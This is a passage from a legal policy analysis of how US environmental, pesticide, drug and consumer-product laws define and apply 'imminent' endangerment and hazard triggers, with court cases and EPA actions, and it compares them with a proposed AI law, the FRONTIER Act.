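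Honeywell sought a stricter test for a site in Jersey City, New Jersey. Between 1895 and 1954, a chromium works had piled up about 1.5 million tons of waste there, 15 to 20 feet deep across 34 acres. The waste contained hexavalent chromium, a known human carcinogen. Honeywell, which inherited the site, eventually covered it with asphalt, concrete and a plastic liner meant to last five years. By the time of the trial, the liner had more than a million holes per acre, and the waste was swelling and cracking the asphalt. The average concentration in the soil was 7,800 parts per million, against a state limit of 240.

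The trial judge required the residents to show, among other things, that there was a population at risk and that the contamination exceeded state limits. They succeeded, and Honeywell appealed. The Third Circuit's *Interfaith Community Organization v. Honeywell International, Inc.* (2005) held that the statute required neither. It protects "health or the environment", so a polluted river can qualify even if nobody lives near it, and "substantial" does not imply a number. Honeywell had argued that its discharges into the river could not be substantial because the state had not yet adopted a limit for chromium in river mud. Under that argument, a company would escape liability whenever regulators had not yet set a limit for its pollutant.

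The court relied on a 1983 Senate report instead of a numerical threshold. The report told judges to assess risk even from "suspected, but not completely substantiated" relationships in imperfect data. This is close to the reasoning in *Ethyl*, so the sliding scale did influence RCRA. The court also agreed that if judges err, they should err towards protecting the public.

Cost is not part of the test, but it can affect the remedy. Honeywell had to dig up and remove the waste. *Third Circuit Affirms Comprehensive Cleanup Injunction*, in the Corporate Counsel Business Journal, put the cost at $400 million. Mallinckrodt argued that an order should not cost more than the benefits it could be shown to deliver. The First Circuit agreed that judges should weigh the hardship to the polluter but rejected a strict cost-benefit rule. It left room to refuse a remedy whose cost far exceeded its likely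 benefits. CERCLA similarly directs judges to grant the relief that "the public interest and the equities of the case" require. Neither section contains such an instruction about cost for officials who issue orders directly.

### What was missing when no endangerment existed

The phrase is broad, but defendants do win, usually because a link between the waste and a possible victim is missing. Gloria Price owned a house on California land that the U.S. Navy had used as a landfill in the 1930s. After she began remedial work, a state agency declared the property an imminent and substantial endangerment. She sued the Navy and lost despite the declaration. Segall, Gates and Maguire (2018), lawyers writing for companies that face such claims, explain that the remaining contamination no longer posed a risk or had a route by which it could reach anyone.

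In a 2009 case against Tyson Foods, Oklahoma asked for an immediate halt to the spreading of poultry litter on farmland, saying that bacteria from the litter were polluting the Illinois River watershed. Tyson answered that the bacteria came from elsewhere and that processing killed those in the litter. The Tenth Circuit accepted that the state did not need to prove actual harm, but held that Oklahoma had not shown even a risk from the litter because it had not linked the litter to the bacteria in the water.

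The claim in *Crandall* failed because the danger had stopped. The aircraft de-icing fluid used at Denver's airport can produce hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas, as it breaks down. Workers at one concourse had complained since 1997, and in 2001 people in an airline lounge there had burning eyes. In September 2005, after two women had sued, maintenance logs recorded toxic levels of the gas in a basement room. The airport moved most de-icing away from the gates at about that time. Five rounds of air tests between November 2005 and March 2008 found no hydrogen sulphide.

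The women wanted an order barring the airport from resuming the old practice. Its officials testified that they had no plans to do so, and the trial judge found the prospect too speculative. The judge also had no evidence of how dangerous the old practice would be once the airport had installed new ventilation fans. The Tenth Circuit affirmed, warning that plaintiffs cannot rely on the word "may" without limit. Unlike seepage from a dump, which continues unless someone intervenes, the gas would return only if the airport changed its plans.

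In 2007 the same court had reversed the dismissal of a claim by a railway, Burlington Northern, which had found tar-like material moving onto its property from a neighbour's land. The trial judge had dismissed the claim partly because the railway could name no injured person, partly because no agency had ordered a cleanup and partly because the railway had watched the tar for years before acting. The appeals court reasoned that the issue was the risk of future harm, and it called the years of watching irrelevant. An agency that waits too long can lose the good cause exception described earlier, but delay doesn't defeat a claim that waste is an imminent endangerment.

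### Has "imminent" lost its force?

The appeals court ruled in the Penobscot case almost five years after the trial, and in the Jersey City case about ten years after the residents sued. A natural objection, which Mallinckrodt made in detail, is that a danger that can wait that long is not imminent in any ordinary sense. The company argued that the phrase as a whole covers only grave harm that will probably happen, and that judges had focused on "may" and overlooked "imminent" and "substantial". RCRA already defines hazardous waste as including waste that poses a substantial "present or potential hazard", so on the broad reading nearly any release of it would be an imminent and substantial endangerment. The company also pointed out that a 1976 Senate report had described section 7003 as "emergency authority".

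The First Circuit replied that the 1976 report concerned a provision that said "is presenting", and that Congress had since changed the words. It added that the stricter readings in older cases came from statutes headed "Emergency Powers", and neither RCRA section has that heading. The standard does overlap with the definition of hazardous waste, but the citizen-suit section also covers ordinary solid waste, for which the words "imminent and substantial" still matter.

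That last answer is incomplete because it gives "imminent" and "substantial" little effect when the waste is hazardous. The cases that defendants won provide a better one. Price lost even though her house stood on a former dump, because the contamination could not reach anyone. "Imminent" therefore still requires a process that is under way and can end in harm. The objection is right that the word no longer puts much limit on how soon the harm must arrive.

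The reading is still well settled. Judges reached it mostly in citizen suits, by interpreting the statute themselves, so the Supreme Court's 2024 decision against deferring to agencies on the meaning of laws gives little reason to reopen it. Those suits also gave the defendants a full trial before any remedy, lasting nine days for Mallinckrodt and two weeks for Honeywell. A loose standard does less damage when a trial comes first. But the same words in section 7003 let the EPA issue an order without a hearing, and the courts that loosened the standard were seldom considering such orders.

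Both sides in a dispute over the FRONTIER Act could draw on these decisions. In the earlier example of a model that could help with a pathogen attack three years away, the Secretary of Commerce would cite the twenty-year carcinogen. The developer would reply that the First Circuit refused to carry the meaning of "imminent" from one statute to another, and gave weight to whether a power was meant for emergencies. If the model were still unreleased, the developer could also cite *Crandall*, since nobody outside the company could misuse it until the company decided to release it. That argument would be much weaker if the model's weights were already public. A legislator who wants to require that the disaster itself be near can avoid the dispute by attaching "imminent" to the harm instead of the risk.

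## How has the EPA used its air and drinking-water emergency powers?

In the waste cases, defendants usually had a full trial before a judge ordered a cleanup. Section 303 of the Clean Air Act and section 1431 of the Safe Drinking Water Act let the EPA itself issue orders over an "imminent and substantial endangerment." The agency has been cautious with both. According to its Inspector General, the EPA had the facts and authority to issue an order over lead in the drinking water of Flint, Michigan, seven months before it did so.

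### How the two sections differ

Both sections have the title *Emergency powers* in the U.S. Code, but they set different conditions.

| | Section 303 (air) | Section 1431 (drinking water) |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | A pollution source "is presenting" the endangerment | A contaminant "may present" the endangerment |
| What the agency must have | "Evidence" | "Information" |
| What the section protects | Public health or welfare, or the environment | Human health |
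| Order or lawsuit | A lawsuit, unless that would be too slow to protect the public | Either |
| State and local authorities | The agency must consult them and try to confirm its information | They must not have acted to protect people; the agency consults them if practicable |
| How long an order lasts | 60 days, or longer if the agency sues | No fixed limit |

*Part 1* of Adashek's history of section 303 traces how Congress developed the EPA's emergency powers over air pollution. In 1970 the EPA could only sue. In 1977 Congress let it issue orders that lasted 24 hours, or 48 if the agency sued in the meantime. In 1990 Congress extended the orders to 60 days, with 14 more (or as long as a court allows) once the agency sues, and stopped requiring the EPA to find that state and local authorities had not acted. Congress kept the words "is presenting" in section 303 throughout, although it had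 replaced them in the hazardous waste law in 1980.

The drinking-water law treats "imminent" more practically than the waste cases do. A House committee wrote in 1974 that officials should judge imminence by the time they would need to prepare an order, go to court and enforce the result. The EPA's *Updated Guidance on Emergency Authority under Section 1431* (Kelley and Leff, 2018) gives the example of polluted groundwater that will not reach a well for several months. The danger can still be imminent, because the remedy could also take months. In the factory example, a weld that might burst within a month would easily qualify, because the agency could not hold a hearing for six weeks.

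As in the waste cases, only the risk has to be imminent, so a contaminant that causes cancer years later can qualify. But the committee excluded risks that are "remote in time", completely speculative or trivial, and it did not want the EPA to use the power where ordinary regulation would protect the public adequately.

### Trinity American: both powers against one factory

In 1997 the EPA used both sections against Trinity American Corporation, which made polyurethane foam in Randolph County, North Carolina. Under section 303 the agency shut down foam and fibre pad production after residents had severe headaches, chest pain and dizziness. According to Adashek, the company could not resume until it submitted a resident safety plan for the agency's approval. People were already ill, so the agency had little difficulty showing that the plant "is presenting" a danger.

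The drinking-water order of 1 July 1997 dealt with a less certain danger. An earlier user of part of the site had emptied vats of solvent waste onto the ground, and Trinity had dumped diesel fuel, wastewater and boiler waste containing chromium. In 1994, state tests found solvents above federal limits in groundwater at the plant. In December 1996, Trinity agreed with the state to sample 19 wells on and around its site every three months.

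The EPA then found that one family's well, about 1,500 feet from the plant, was too polluted to drink from. About 100 homes stood in the direction the groundwater flowed, and not all of their wells had been tested. The agency ordered Trinity to find and test every well in a wedge of land reaching three-quarters of a mile from the plant. The company had to repeat the tests every 90 days and supply clean water to anyone whose well failed.

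Trinity asked the Fourth Circuit to overturn the order, arguing that North Carolina was already dealing with the pollution and that no evidence showed anyone was drinking contaminated water. Writing for a unanimous panel, Judge Motz (1998) rejected both arguments in *Trinity American Corporation v. the United States Environmental Protection Agency*. The court reasoned that if any state action could block the EPA, a minor or useless step by a state would leave the public unprotected. State action therefore blocks the EPA only if it is adequate, and the EPA judges whether it is. North Carolina had sampled 79 of the wells, but its methods did not meet federal standards.

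On the second argument, the EPA needed to show only an "imminent likelihood" that people might consume contaminated water if nobody acted. The court asked whether the agency had a rational basis for its conclusions and did not reweigh the science. That test is much easier for the agency than the trials in the waste cases, but the order was also modest. It mostly required testing, and Trinity had to supply water only where a test showed the need. In *W.R. Grace & Co v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Ambro (2001) later concluded for the Third Circuit that the EPA cannot order a cleanup under section 1431 where there is no threat to health.

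### Flint: seven months without an order

In April 2014 Flint, a city of nearly 100,000 people, stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began drawing it from the Flint River. The river water was corrosive, and the city did not add the chemical that keeps lead in pipes from dissolving into the water. Residents soon complained to the EPA about the water's colour and smell.

In February 2015 Michigan's environment department told the EPA that Flint had corrosion control. In April the department admitted that Flint had none, but claimed that none was required. By June the EPA's regional office for Michigan, Region 5, knew of at least four homes with lead above 15 parts per billion, the level at which a water utility may have to take action. On 24 June one of the office's managers wrote an interim report describing major public health concerns. On 9 July the mayor told residents that the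 water was safe to drink.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2016) concluded that Region 5 could have issued a section 1431 order in June 2015. The region believed it had no power to issue one because the state was acting. Trinity had made essentially the same argument and lost in 1998, although the Fourth Circuit's decision did not bind courts in Michigan. The EPA had also instructed regional staff in 1991 guidance to issue an order if state action was too weak or too slow. Headquarters enforcement staff learned the details in September and recommended an order, but the region still declined.

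Region 5 did press the state informally. In July the state agreed to require corrosion control as soon as possible, but in August it gave the city until 1 January 2016 to start. Meanwhile, private researchers found lead in many homes and rising levels in children's blood. The city returned to Detroit's water in October and began adding extra corrosion inhibitor in December. The EPA issued its order on 21 January 2016, after the governor and the President had declared emergencies.

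By then the main repairs had begun, so the order came too late to prevent much of the exposure. The EPA's *Emergency Administrative Order* gave the state five days to set up a public website for test results, and the city and state ten days to provide an inventory of homes with lead pipes. It also barred Flint from changing its water source again without a published plan. These terms addressed a real problem, because the city had not given the EPA the measurements that would show whether the treatment was working. An order in June could have required bottled water or immediate treatment while the lead was still spreading, though nobody can say how quickly the city would have complied.

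The order stayed in force for about nine years, until the EPA lifted it on 19 May 2025, after Flint had met all its requirements (EPA, 2025). By then the city had replaced more than 97% of its lead pipes, according to *EPA ends emergency order for Flint's water* (Willson, 2025). Section 1431 sets no end date, so the agency could use an emergency order to supervise a city's water system for years without asking a court to extend it.

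The EPA told the Inspector General that its public database omits some section 1431 orders, so no complete public count exists. Of the orders in the database, the vast majority arose in Wyoming and in Indian country, where the EPA runs the drinking-water programme itself. Most went to businesses and federal facilities. Before Flint, the EPA rarely issued orders to cities in states that run their own programmes, so Region 5's reluctance matched the agency's usual practice.

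### Limetree Bay: sixty days and then a judge

The EPA moved faster in 2021 against the Limetree Bay refinery on St. Croix, in the US Virgin Islands. The refinery's flares, which burn off waste gas, had failed, releasing sulphurous gases and showering nearby homes with oil droplets. Oil fell on residents twice and hundreds of people became ill, according to *US Environmental Protection Agency orders Virgin Islands refinery to shut down*, a press report reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The company stopped some operations itself on 12 May, and two days later the EPA used section 303 to order it to stop all operations.

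The order also required outside audits of the refinery and a plan to fix any problems they found. It would have expired after 60 days, but the government sued on 12 July, one day before the deadline, and the company agreed to a stipulation that extended the order's terms. By then the refinery was idle, which raises the question of whether a danger still exists once the activity causing it has stopped. The plaintiffs in the Denver airport case lost on that question. The Justice Department (2021) argued in its complaint that the refinery could not safely restart without the audits and repairs. Because the company settled, no judge had to decide whether an idle refinery "is presenting" an endangerment.

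The 60-day limit forced the government to put its case before a court. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit on provisional orders would not, because the Secretary of Commerce could follow a provisional order with a final one and leave it to the developer to sue.

The EPA Administrator said the Limetree shutdown was only the fourth time the agency had moved to halt operations under section 303, according to Bloomberg Law's *Regan Touts St. Croix Refinery Shutdown as Environmental Justice* (2021). The reposted press report gave a similar figure for all uses of the section, but that is too low. Adashek found 16 uses between 1971 and 2023, beginning with a court order against 23 industrial plants in Birmingham, Alabama. The three shutdowns before Limetree were of a chemical plant in 1994 and of Trinity and an asbestos-contaminated refinery in 1997.

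Many of the 16 followed visible harm. The chemical plant, for example, had released hydrogen sulphide that put people in hospital. But in 2014 the EPA ordered a frozen dessert company to remove about 2,000 pounds of ammonia from its freezer system and make repairs, apparently to prevent a leak. The phrase "is presenting" can therefore cover an existing dangerous condition, even if no accident has happened yet.

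### Denka: can a cancer risk be imminent?

The EPA's action against Denka tested whether section 303 could be used against a slower harm. Denka's plant in St. John the Baptist Parish, Louisiana, was the only US producer of neoprene, a synthetic rubber, and emitted chloroprene, which the EPA classes as a likely human carcinogen. Adashek lists the case as an order, but the government filed it in 2023 as a lawsuit, which section 303 normally requires.

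The dispute was whether long-term exposure can create an imminent endangerment. The government could argue that people were breathing the chemical every day, so the endangerment was already present even if the cancers would appear years later. Courts accepted that reasoning in the waste cases, and Congress accepted it for drinking water in 1974. Denka could answer that section 303 uses the words "is presenting" and that long-running emissions belong under ordinary regulation. It could also cite the First Circuit, which contrasted the waste laws with older, stricter provisions headed "Emergency Powers". The heading alone should not decide the question, because section 1431 has the same heading and its drafters expressly allowed for latent disease.

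The government dropped the suit in 2025, before any court had ruled on the question. Adashek had thought the case might give a higher court its first chance to interpret section 303. It is therefore still unsettled how the section's trigger applies to slow harms. The litigation lasted about two years and produced no order to cut the emissions.

### Why the agency waited

The delays had different causes. In Flint, the "may present" standard for danger was easy to meet, but the region did not issue an order because it misread the separate condition about state action. The division of authority inside the EPA made the delay worse. Regional heads could issue orders, while the headquarters enforcement office could do so only in cases that crossed regions or had national significance. The Administrator could have intervened at any time, but her staff and the enforcement office relied on the region's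 view until January 2016.

The EPA has since clarified the law. Kelley and Leff explain that a state need not have "failed" before the agency steps in, and that a note of a telephone call can be enough to document the state's position. Since January 2017, regional offices have also had to consult headquarters before issuing a section 1431 order, and headquarters usually answers within 24 to 48 hours. Consultation may produce better orders, but it would not have solved the problem in Flint, where headquarters wanted an order and the region refused. On the day of the Flint order, the Administrator also adopted a policy that encourages staff to report serious health threats to senior officials.

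The EPA's power under section 1431 is discretionary, so citizens cannot sue to make the agency use it. People living near a waste dump, however, can bring a citizen suit of their own.

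## How does pesticide law measure an imminent hazard?

Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), which the EPA administers, a hazard is imminent if serious harm is likely before the agency could finish its ordinary procedure. Congress put this test into the law two years before a House committee took a similar approach to drinking water, tying the imminence of a danger to the time a remedy would take. FIFRA's is the only trigger discussed so far that sets its own time frame.

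### Three ways to stop a pesticide

A company needs a registration, a kind of licence, before it can sell a pesticide. To get one, it has to show that the product will not generally cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". The environment includes people, and "unreasonable" takes account of the product's economic and social benefits as well as its risks. If the EPA later doubts that a pesticide meets this test, section 6 of the law (*Administrative review; suspension* in the U.S. Code) gives it three procedures.

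| | Cancellation | Ordinary suspension | Emergency suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the EPA must find | The pesticide appears to cause unreasonable adverse effects | An imminent hazard during the time that cancellation would take | An imminent hazard, and an emergency that leaves no time for a hearing first |
| Who can demand a hearing | Anyone the decision harms | The company that holds the registration | The company that holds the registration |
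| When it takes effect | After 30 days, or after the hearing and decision if someone demands one | After five days, or after a quick hearing and decision if the company demands one | At once |

Cancellation is slow. The EPA ordinarily has to send its analysis to the Secretary of Agriculture 60 days before it issues a cancellation notice, and the hearing can involve a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. In 1972 a Senate committee complained that cancelling the insecticide mirex had taken 13 months and the weedkiller amitrol two and a half years.

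A suspension hearing must begin within five days of the company's request. The presiding officer has ten days after the evidence closes to make recommendations, and the Administrator has seven more days to decide. But the law doesn't limit how long the parties can spend presenting evidence, and in 2024 the EPA assumed that a suspension hearing would take about four months.

An emergency order takes effect before the company hears of it and stays in force during the hearing. It expires after 90 days unless the EPA has started to cancel the registration. The company can go straight to a federal district court, which may pause the order if it is arbitrary or if the EPA broke the required procedure. The FRONTIER Act would allow early review of a provisional order only on constitutional grounds.

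### A clock inside the definition

FIFRA defines an imminent hazard as a situation in which "continued use of a pesticide during the time required for cancellation" would likely cause unreasonable adverse effects. An unreasonable hazard to the survival of an endangered species also qualifies. The law on transporting hazardous materials has a similar definition.

Suppose a weedkiller is seeping towards a village's wells and will reach them in 15 months, but cancellation would take two years. The villagers would be drinking the weedkiller for nine months before the EPA could finish the cancellation, so the hazard is imminent. It isn't an emergency, because a four-month suspension hearing would end well before the weedkiller reached the wells. If the weedkiller were two months away, the EPA could issue an emergency order. If it were 30 months away, the EPA would have to rely on cancellation.

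If the EPA shortened its cancellation hearings to one year, the weedkiller 15 months from the wells would no longer be an imminent hazard, although the chemical hadn't changed. A slow agency therefore has a wider emergency power than a fast one. This suits the purpose of suspension, which is to protect people when the ordinary procedure can't. The definition also depends on an ordinary procedure of predictable length. The federal government doesn't license frontier models, so an AI law that copied it would have no such procedure to measure imminence against.

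Imminence is harder to judge when a disease takes years to develop. In the 1970s Velsicol, which made the insecticides heptachlor and chlordane, opposed suspending them during cancellation proceedings of 12 to 18 months. The company argued that stopping their use for such a short time would have no appreciable health benefit, because both were already widespread in the environment and cancer develops slowly. The Administrator answered that people exposed during those months could face an irreversible risk later, according to a comment in the Environmental Law Reporter (1976).

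The Administrator's answer fits the statute better because the definition requires the *use* of the pesticide to fall within the time that cancellation takes, while the harm from that use can come later. In November 1976 the D.C. Circuit upheld the suspension of both chemicals for certain uses, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1977). The hazardous waste cases reached much the same result, but pesticide law still limits when the dangerous exposure can happen.

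### How likely, and at what cost?

The likelihood test comes from a dispute over aldrin and dieldrin, two related insecticides. In December 1970 the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, asked the EPA to suspend them immediately. The Administrator began to cancel them in March 1971 but declined to suspend them in the meantime, and the group sued.

Judge Leventhal wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Environmental Defense Fund Inc v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1972), five months before Congress enacted the definition. He wrote that a hazard is imminent, even without a crisis, if there is a "substantial likelihood that serious harm will be experienced during the year ..." that the administrative process would realistically take. The EPA later suspended both insecticides after a hearing. Shell and the Department of Agriculture were among those who challenged its evidence, but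 the court applied the same test and upheld the suspension in April 1975.

The phrase "substantial likelihood" does not specify a percentage. In a 1971 case about DDT, the same court had already told officials to consider both the size and the probability of the harm, much as it later did with its sliding scale in *Ethyl*.

Benefits count too, because the definition refers to *unreasonable* effects. A pesticide that will probably injure a few people within two years is not an imminent hazard if its benefits over those two years outweigh the injuries. The air, water and waste triggers contain no such test. Pesticide law makes the test easier for the EPA to meet by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the product on sale. If nobody can show what the benefits are worth, the uncertainty counts against the pesticide. The short period also helps the EPA, since a few months of use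 are seldom worth much unless they include the planting season.

### 1979: a disputed study of miscarriages

The EPA first used the emergency power on 28 February 1979, against the weedkillers 2,4,5-T and silvex. Foresters sprayed 2,4,5-T on the Oregon coast each spring. Both products contained traces of TCDD, a dioxin formed during manufacture. TCDD had harmed unborn or newborn monkeys and rats at doses of a few billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight.

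Evidence about people was much more limited. In 1978 nine women near Alsea, Oregon, told the EPA that spraying had caused their miscarriages. The agency sent questionnaires about their cases to ten reviewers, mostly obstetricians and gynaecologists, and all ten concluded that the data did not show a link. The EPA then commissioned a larger study, Alsea II, from Colorado State University.

The researchers counted the miscarriages recorded by seven hospitals between 1972 and 1977 and compared them with the number of live births in each area. The rate was higher in the sprayed area than in either a nearby town or a control area in eastern Oregon. It peaked in June, and the monthly figures followed the spraying by two or three months. The researchers warned that "correlation does not necessarily mean causation". Their report reached the EPA about a month before the order, as the March spraying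 season approached.

Dow Chemical, the main manufacturer of 2,4,5-T, publicly attacked the study and sued six days after the order. Its most serious objection was that the researchers had counted only women who went to a hospital. If doctors near the coast sent more of their patients to hospitals than doctors in the east, the coastal rate would look higher even if spraying had no effect. Dow added that some women from the control area had gone to Idaho hospitals that the study left out. Its experts attributed the apparent link with spraying to an unusual number of miscarriages in June 1976 alone. The EPA had not studied silvex in people, but acted against it because it was similar to 2,4,5-T and foresters would probably have switched to it.

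In *Dow Chemical Co. v. Blum* (1979), decided on 12 April after a four-day hearing, Judge James Harvey of the federal district court in eastern Michigan became the first judge to interpret "emergency" in this law. He compared an emergency suspension to a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue to prevent harm while preparing to hear both sides. He also adapted the D.C. Circuit's test to cover a shorter period. Under his version, an emergency exists if there is a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the three or four months that a suspension hearing would take. A court should consider how serious, immediate and probable the harm is, the benefits of the pesticide over those months, and the information the agency had at the time.

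Harvey accepted that several of Dow's criticisms raised serious doubts about the study. But Dow had no hard data showing that hospital practice differed between the areas, and a more thorough study would not have been finished before the spraying season began. He left the order in force "with great reluctance" and said he would not have issued it himself on the same information. To win, Dow would have had to show that the EPA's conclusions had no foundation at all, which was nearly impossible given the animal tests.

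The order therefore rested on good evidence that the dioxin was dangerous and weak evidence that spraying had harmed anyone in Oregon. A developer challenging an order based on a disputed AI test would have the same difficulty in court, since a judge could find the test unconvincing and still think the agency's reliance on it rational.

A fight over subpoenas for unfinished studies of the dioxin, described in the Environmental Law Reporter (1980), then helped prolong the cancellation proceeding. The EPA did not cancel the last registrations of 2,4,5-T until 1985.

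### 1983 and 1986: groundwater and growers

In September 1983 the EPA used the power against ethylene dibromide, which farmers injected into soil to kill worms that attack roots. The chemical caused cancer in laboratory animals, and officials had found it in groundwater in several states. The agency had been reviewing the chemical since 1977, so the new evidence was that it was reaching water people might drink. In February 1984 the EPA also stopped its use on stored grain.

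The EPA's next order went badly in court. On 7 October 1986 the agency suspended all uses of dinoseb, a weedkiller found in about 300 products. New information suggested that it could cause birth defects in the children of women exposed during pregnancy, damage men's fertility and poison people who handled it. Four manufacturers requested a hearing but withdrew their requests within two weeks. Only registration holders could demand a suspension hearing, so the growers who depended on dinoseb never got one.

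In April 1987, fruit and vegetable growers in the Pacific Northwest sued over the EPA's emergency order against the pesticide dinoseb. A federal judge in Oregon soon ruled the order arbitrary and let them use dinoseb again under safety conditions he wrote himself. In *Love v. Thomas* (1988), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that the EPA had not properly investigated the economic effects. Losses that looked minor nationally could be severe for growers in one region. According to Crowell & Moring's *EPA's First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA*, the court found that the agency could not have performed "even a rough and ready balancing" of risks and benefits. But the court canceled the judge's conditions, because the law allows a court only to put an order on hold, not to rewrite it.

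The growers had sued nearly six months after the order. The EPA argued that once the manufacturers had dropped their hearing requests, nobody could challenge the order in court. The majority disagreed. Judge Norris dissented, calling the majority's reading of the statute "tortured and hypertechnical". Farmworkers and their unions asked the Supreme Court to take the case, warning that the decision would discourage emergency orders. In its *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition*, the Justice Department told the Court that the ruling was wrong but did not need review. It conceded that the decision might sometimes make the EPA less willing to act. By then the manufacturers had agreed to give up their registrations in a settlement that let some growers in the Northwest use part of the remaining stock for a time.

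The evidence of birth defects was much the same in Oregon as in Florida. The EPA lost because it had given too little attention to the pesticide's benefits. Including benefits in an emergency trigger has a drawback, since the agency has to collect economic data when it has the least time. But the growers' losses were real, and the manufacturers' decision to give up had left them without anyone to speak for them.

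### 2024: eleven years of waiting for DCPA

The EPA did not issue another emergency suspension for almost 38 years. On 6 August 2024 it suspended DCPA, a weedkiller sold as Dacthal and used mostly on crops such as broccoli, cabbage and onions.

The delay began with missing data. In 2013 the EPA required AMVAC Chemical Corporation, the sole manufacturer of DCPA, to submit more than 20 studies by January 2016, including one on how DCPA affects the thyroid before and after birth. AMVAC sent several inadequate studies and left out others, including the thyroid study, as the EPA (2024) recounted when it cancelled the product. In April 2022 the agency gave notice that it would suspend one DCPA registration because of the missing data. AMVAC submitted the thyroid study that August.

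FIFRA allows that kind of suspension without any finding of danger. The EPA called its notice "very rarely used", but it could have issued one years earlier. The notice may not be the only reason AMVAC submitted the study, since the company had already submitted a preliminary report in 2021. Still, the agency could not show an imminent hazard until it had data that the manufacturer controlled. A power to halt a product whose maker withholds tests would address that problem more directly than a looser definition of danger.

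The study found that DCPA lowered thyroid hormones in rat fetuses at 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight per day, while the mothers were unaffected at ten times that dose. The EPA estimated that some workers were absorbing up to 2.42 milligrams per kilogram per day. In human fetuses, low thyroid hormone can cause low birth weight and permanent damage to the developing brain. Since the mother would notice nothing, parents and doctors would be unlikely to connect a child's later difficulties with a pesticide.

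The EPA published its risk assessment in May 2023 and then negotiated with AMVAC for about a year. The company offered to end the use of DCPA on turf, ban spraying within 200 feet of homes and limit how much each worker could handle in a day. The EPA normally wants the dose that caused no harm in animals to be at least 100 times a worker's exposure. It calculated that AMVAC's proposals would bring this ratio to 98 for people who mixed and sprayed the product. The EPA rejected the proposals anyway, because nobody would record how much each worker handled and the limit would be very hard to enforce.

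By April 2024 AMVAC had also voluntarily stopped selling the product. The EPA replied that it could not enforce a promise and that growers could still lawfully use the stocks they had, and it based its emergency finding on this reasoning. In the order, printed in the Federal Register (2024), the agency assumed that cancellation would take at least 18 months and a suspension hearing about four, and found that pregnant women would probably be exposed during both.

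The EPA had also learned from *Love v. Thomas*, and its order included a crop-by-crop account of what growers would lose. Growers of bok choy, collards and kale could lose up to 20% of gross revenue. Broccoli growers who could hire hand weeders faced extra costs of about $40 an acre, or 1% of revenue. Growers of green onions and leeks in California had no other registered weedkiller to apply before the crop emerged. The EPA expected consumers to pay almost nothing more, because these vegetables trade on a world market. It judged that the risks to unborn children outweighed the losses.

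No court tested the order. AMVAC soon told the EPA that it would give up its remaining registrations, and on 22 October 2024, 11 weeks after the suspension, the agency announced the final cancellation. A court might well have asked why, if this was an emergency, two years of study and negotiation had followed the thyroid results. The EPA could have answered that the definition covers only what will happen during the coming hearing. That reading is correct, but pregnant women went on working in treated fields for most of those two years. No later emergency suspension of a pesticide is known.

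### The drug law's version

Drug law states its emergency standard more briefly than pesticide law and gives the decision to a much higher-ranking official. Under section 505(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the government can suspend approval of a drug immediately, with a quick hearing afterwards, if it finds "an imminent hazard to the public health". Only the Secretary of Health and Human Services can make that finding, and the statute forbids the Secretary to delegate the power, even to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and knows most about them.

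The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act doesn't define "imminent hazard," but an FDA regulation supplies a test close to the one in pesticide law. Under the regulation, an imminent hazard exists when a situation needs immediate correction and should not continue while a hearing takes place. The injury does not have to have occurred.

In July 1977 Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, used his imminent-hazard power against phenformin, a diabetes pill that could cause lactic acidosis, an often fatal build-up of acid in the blood. He gave doctors about 90 days to move patients to other treatments. The delay was sensible because stopping the drug overnight could have harmed people who relied on it, but 90 days seems long for a hazard described as "imminent".

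Doctors who treated diabetics sued, and in *Forsham v. Califano* (1977) a federal judge in Washington refused to block the suspension of phenformin. Judge Harvey relied on that decision two years later when he required Dow to show a complete lack of foundation for the EPA's conclusions. The FDA permanently withdrew approval of phenformin in 1978. No later Secretary is known to have used the suspension power.

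## Why does the Consumer Product Safety Commission so rarely sue over imminent hazards?

The government has rarely used its emergency power over consumer products either. Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in 1972, and the federal agency oversees thousands of kinds of household and recreational goods. Court records and the agency's announcements document four lawsuits over imminent hazards, three before 1988 and one in July 2026.

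### A power to sue

Section 12 of the Consumer Product Safety Act (Title 15 of the U.S. Code) defines an imminently hazardous product as one that "presents imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness, or severe personal injury". Under this section, the Commission must sue in federal district court rather than ban or recall the product itself. It can sue to have the product seized, or sue the manufacturer, distributor or retailer. If the court agrees about the danger, it may order a public warning, a recall, repairs, refunds or any other temporary or permanent relief needed to protect people.

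The risk must already exist, as under the air pollution law, and the threatened injury must be grave. The section does not define "imminent" or "unreasonable." The word "unreasonable" suggests weighing the risk against the product's usefulness, as pesticide law does. But in 1990 Congress added that the Commission need not compare the costs and benefits of a remedy before it sues.

For less urgent dangers, which the Act calls substantial product hazards, section 15 lets the Commission issue an order itself after a hearing. The U.S. Code also allows it to order certain steps, such as notifying the public, without holding a hearing first if it has notified the manufacturer, determined that a product is imminently hazardous and filed a section 12 suit. The announcement of the 2026 suit mentions no such order.

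| Year | Product | Harm the government alleged | Known ruling on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | The Zipper, a fairground ride | Four deaths and two serious injuries | None |
| 1977 | Aluminium wiring in homes | Fires | None |
| 1987 | All-terrain vehicles | Hundreds of deaths and thousands of severe injuries | None; the parties settled |
| 2026 | Immersion water heaters | 235 fire-related incidents | None by the end of July 2026 |

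### Two suits over the meaning of "consumer product"

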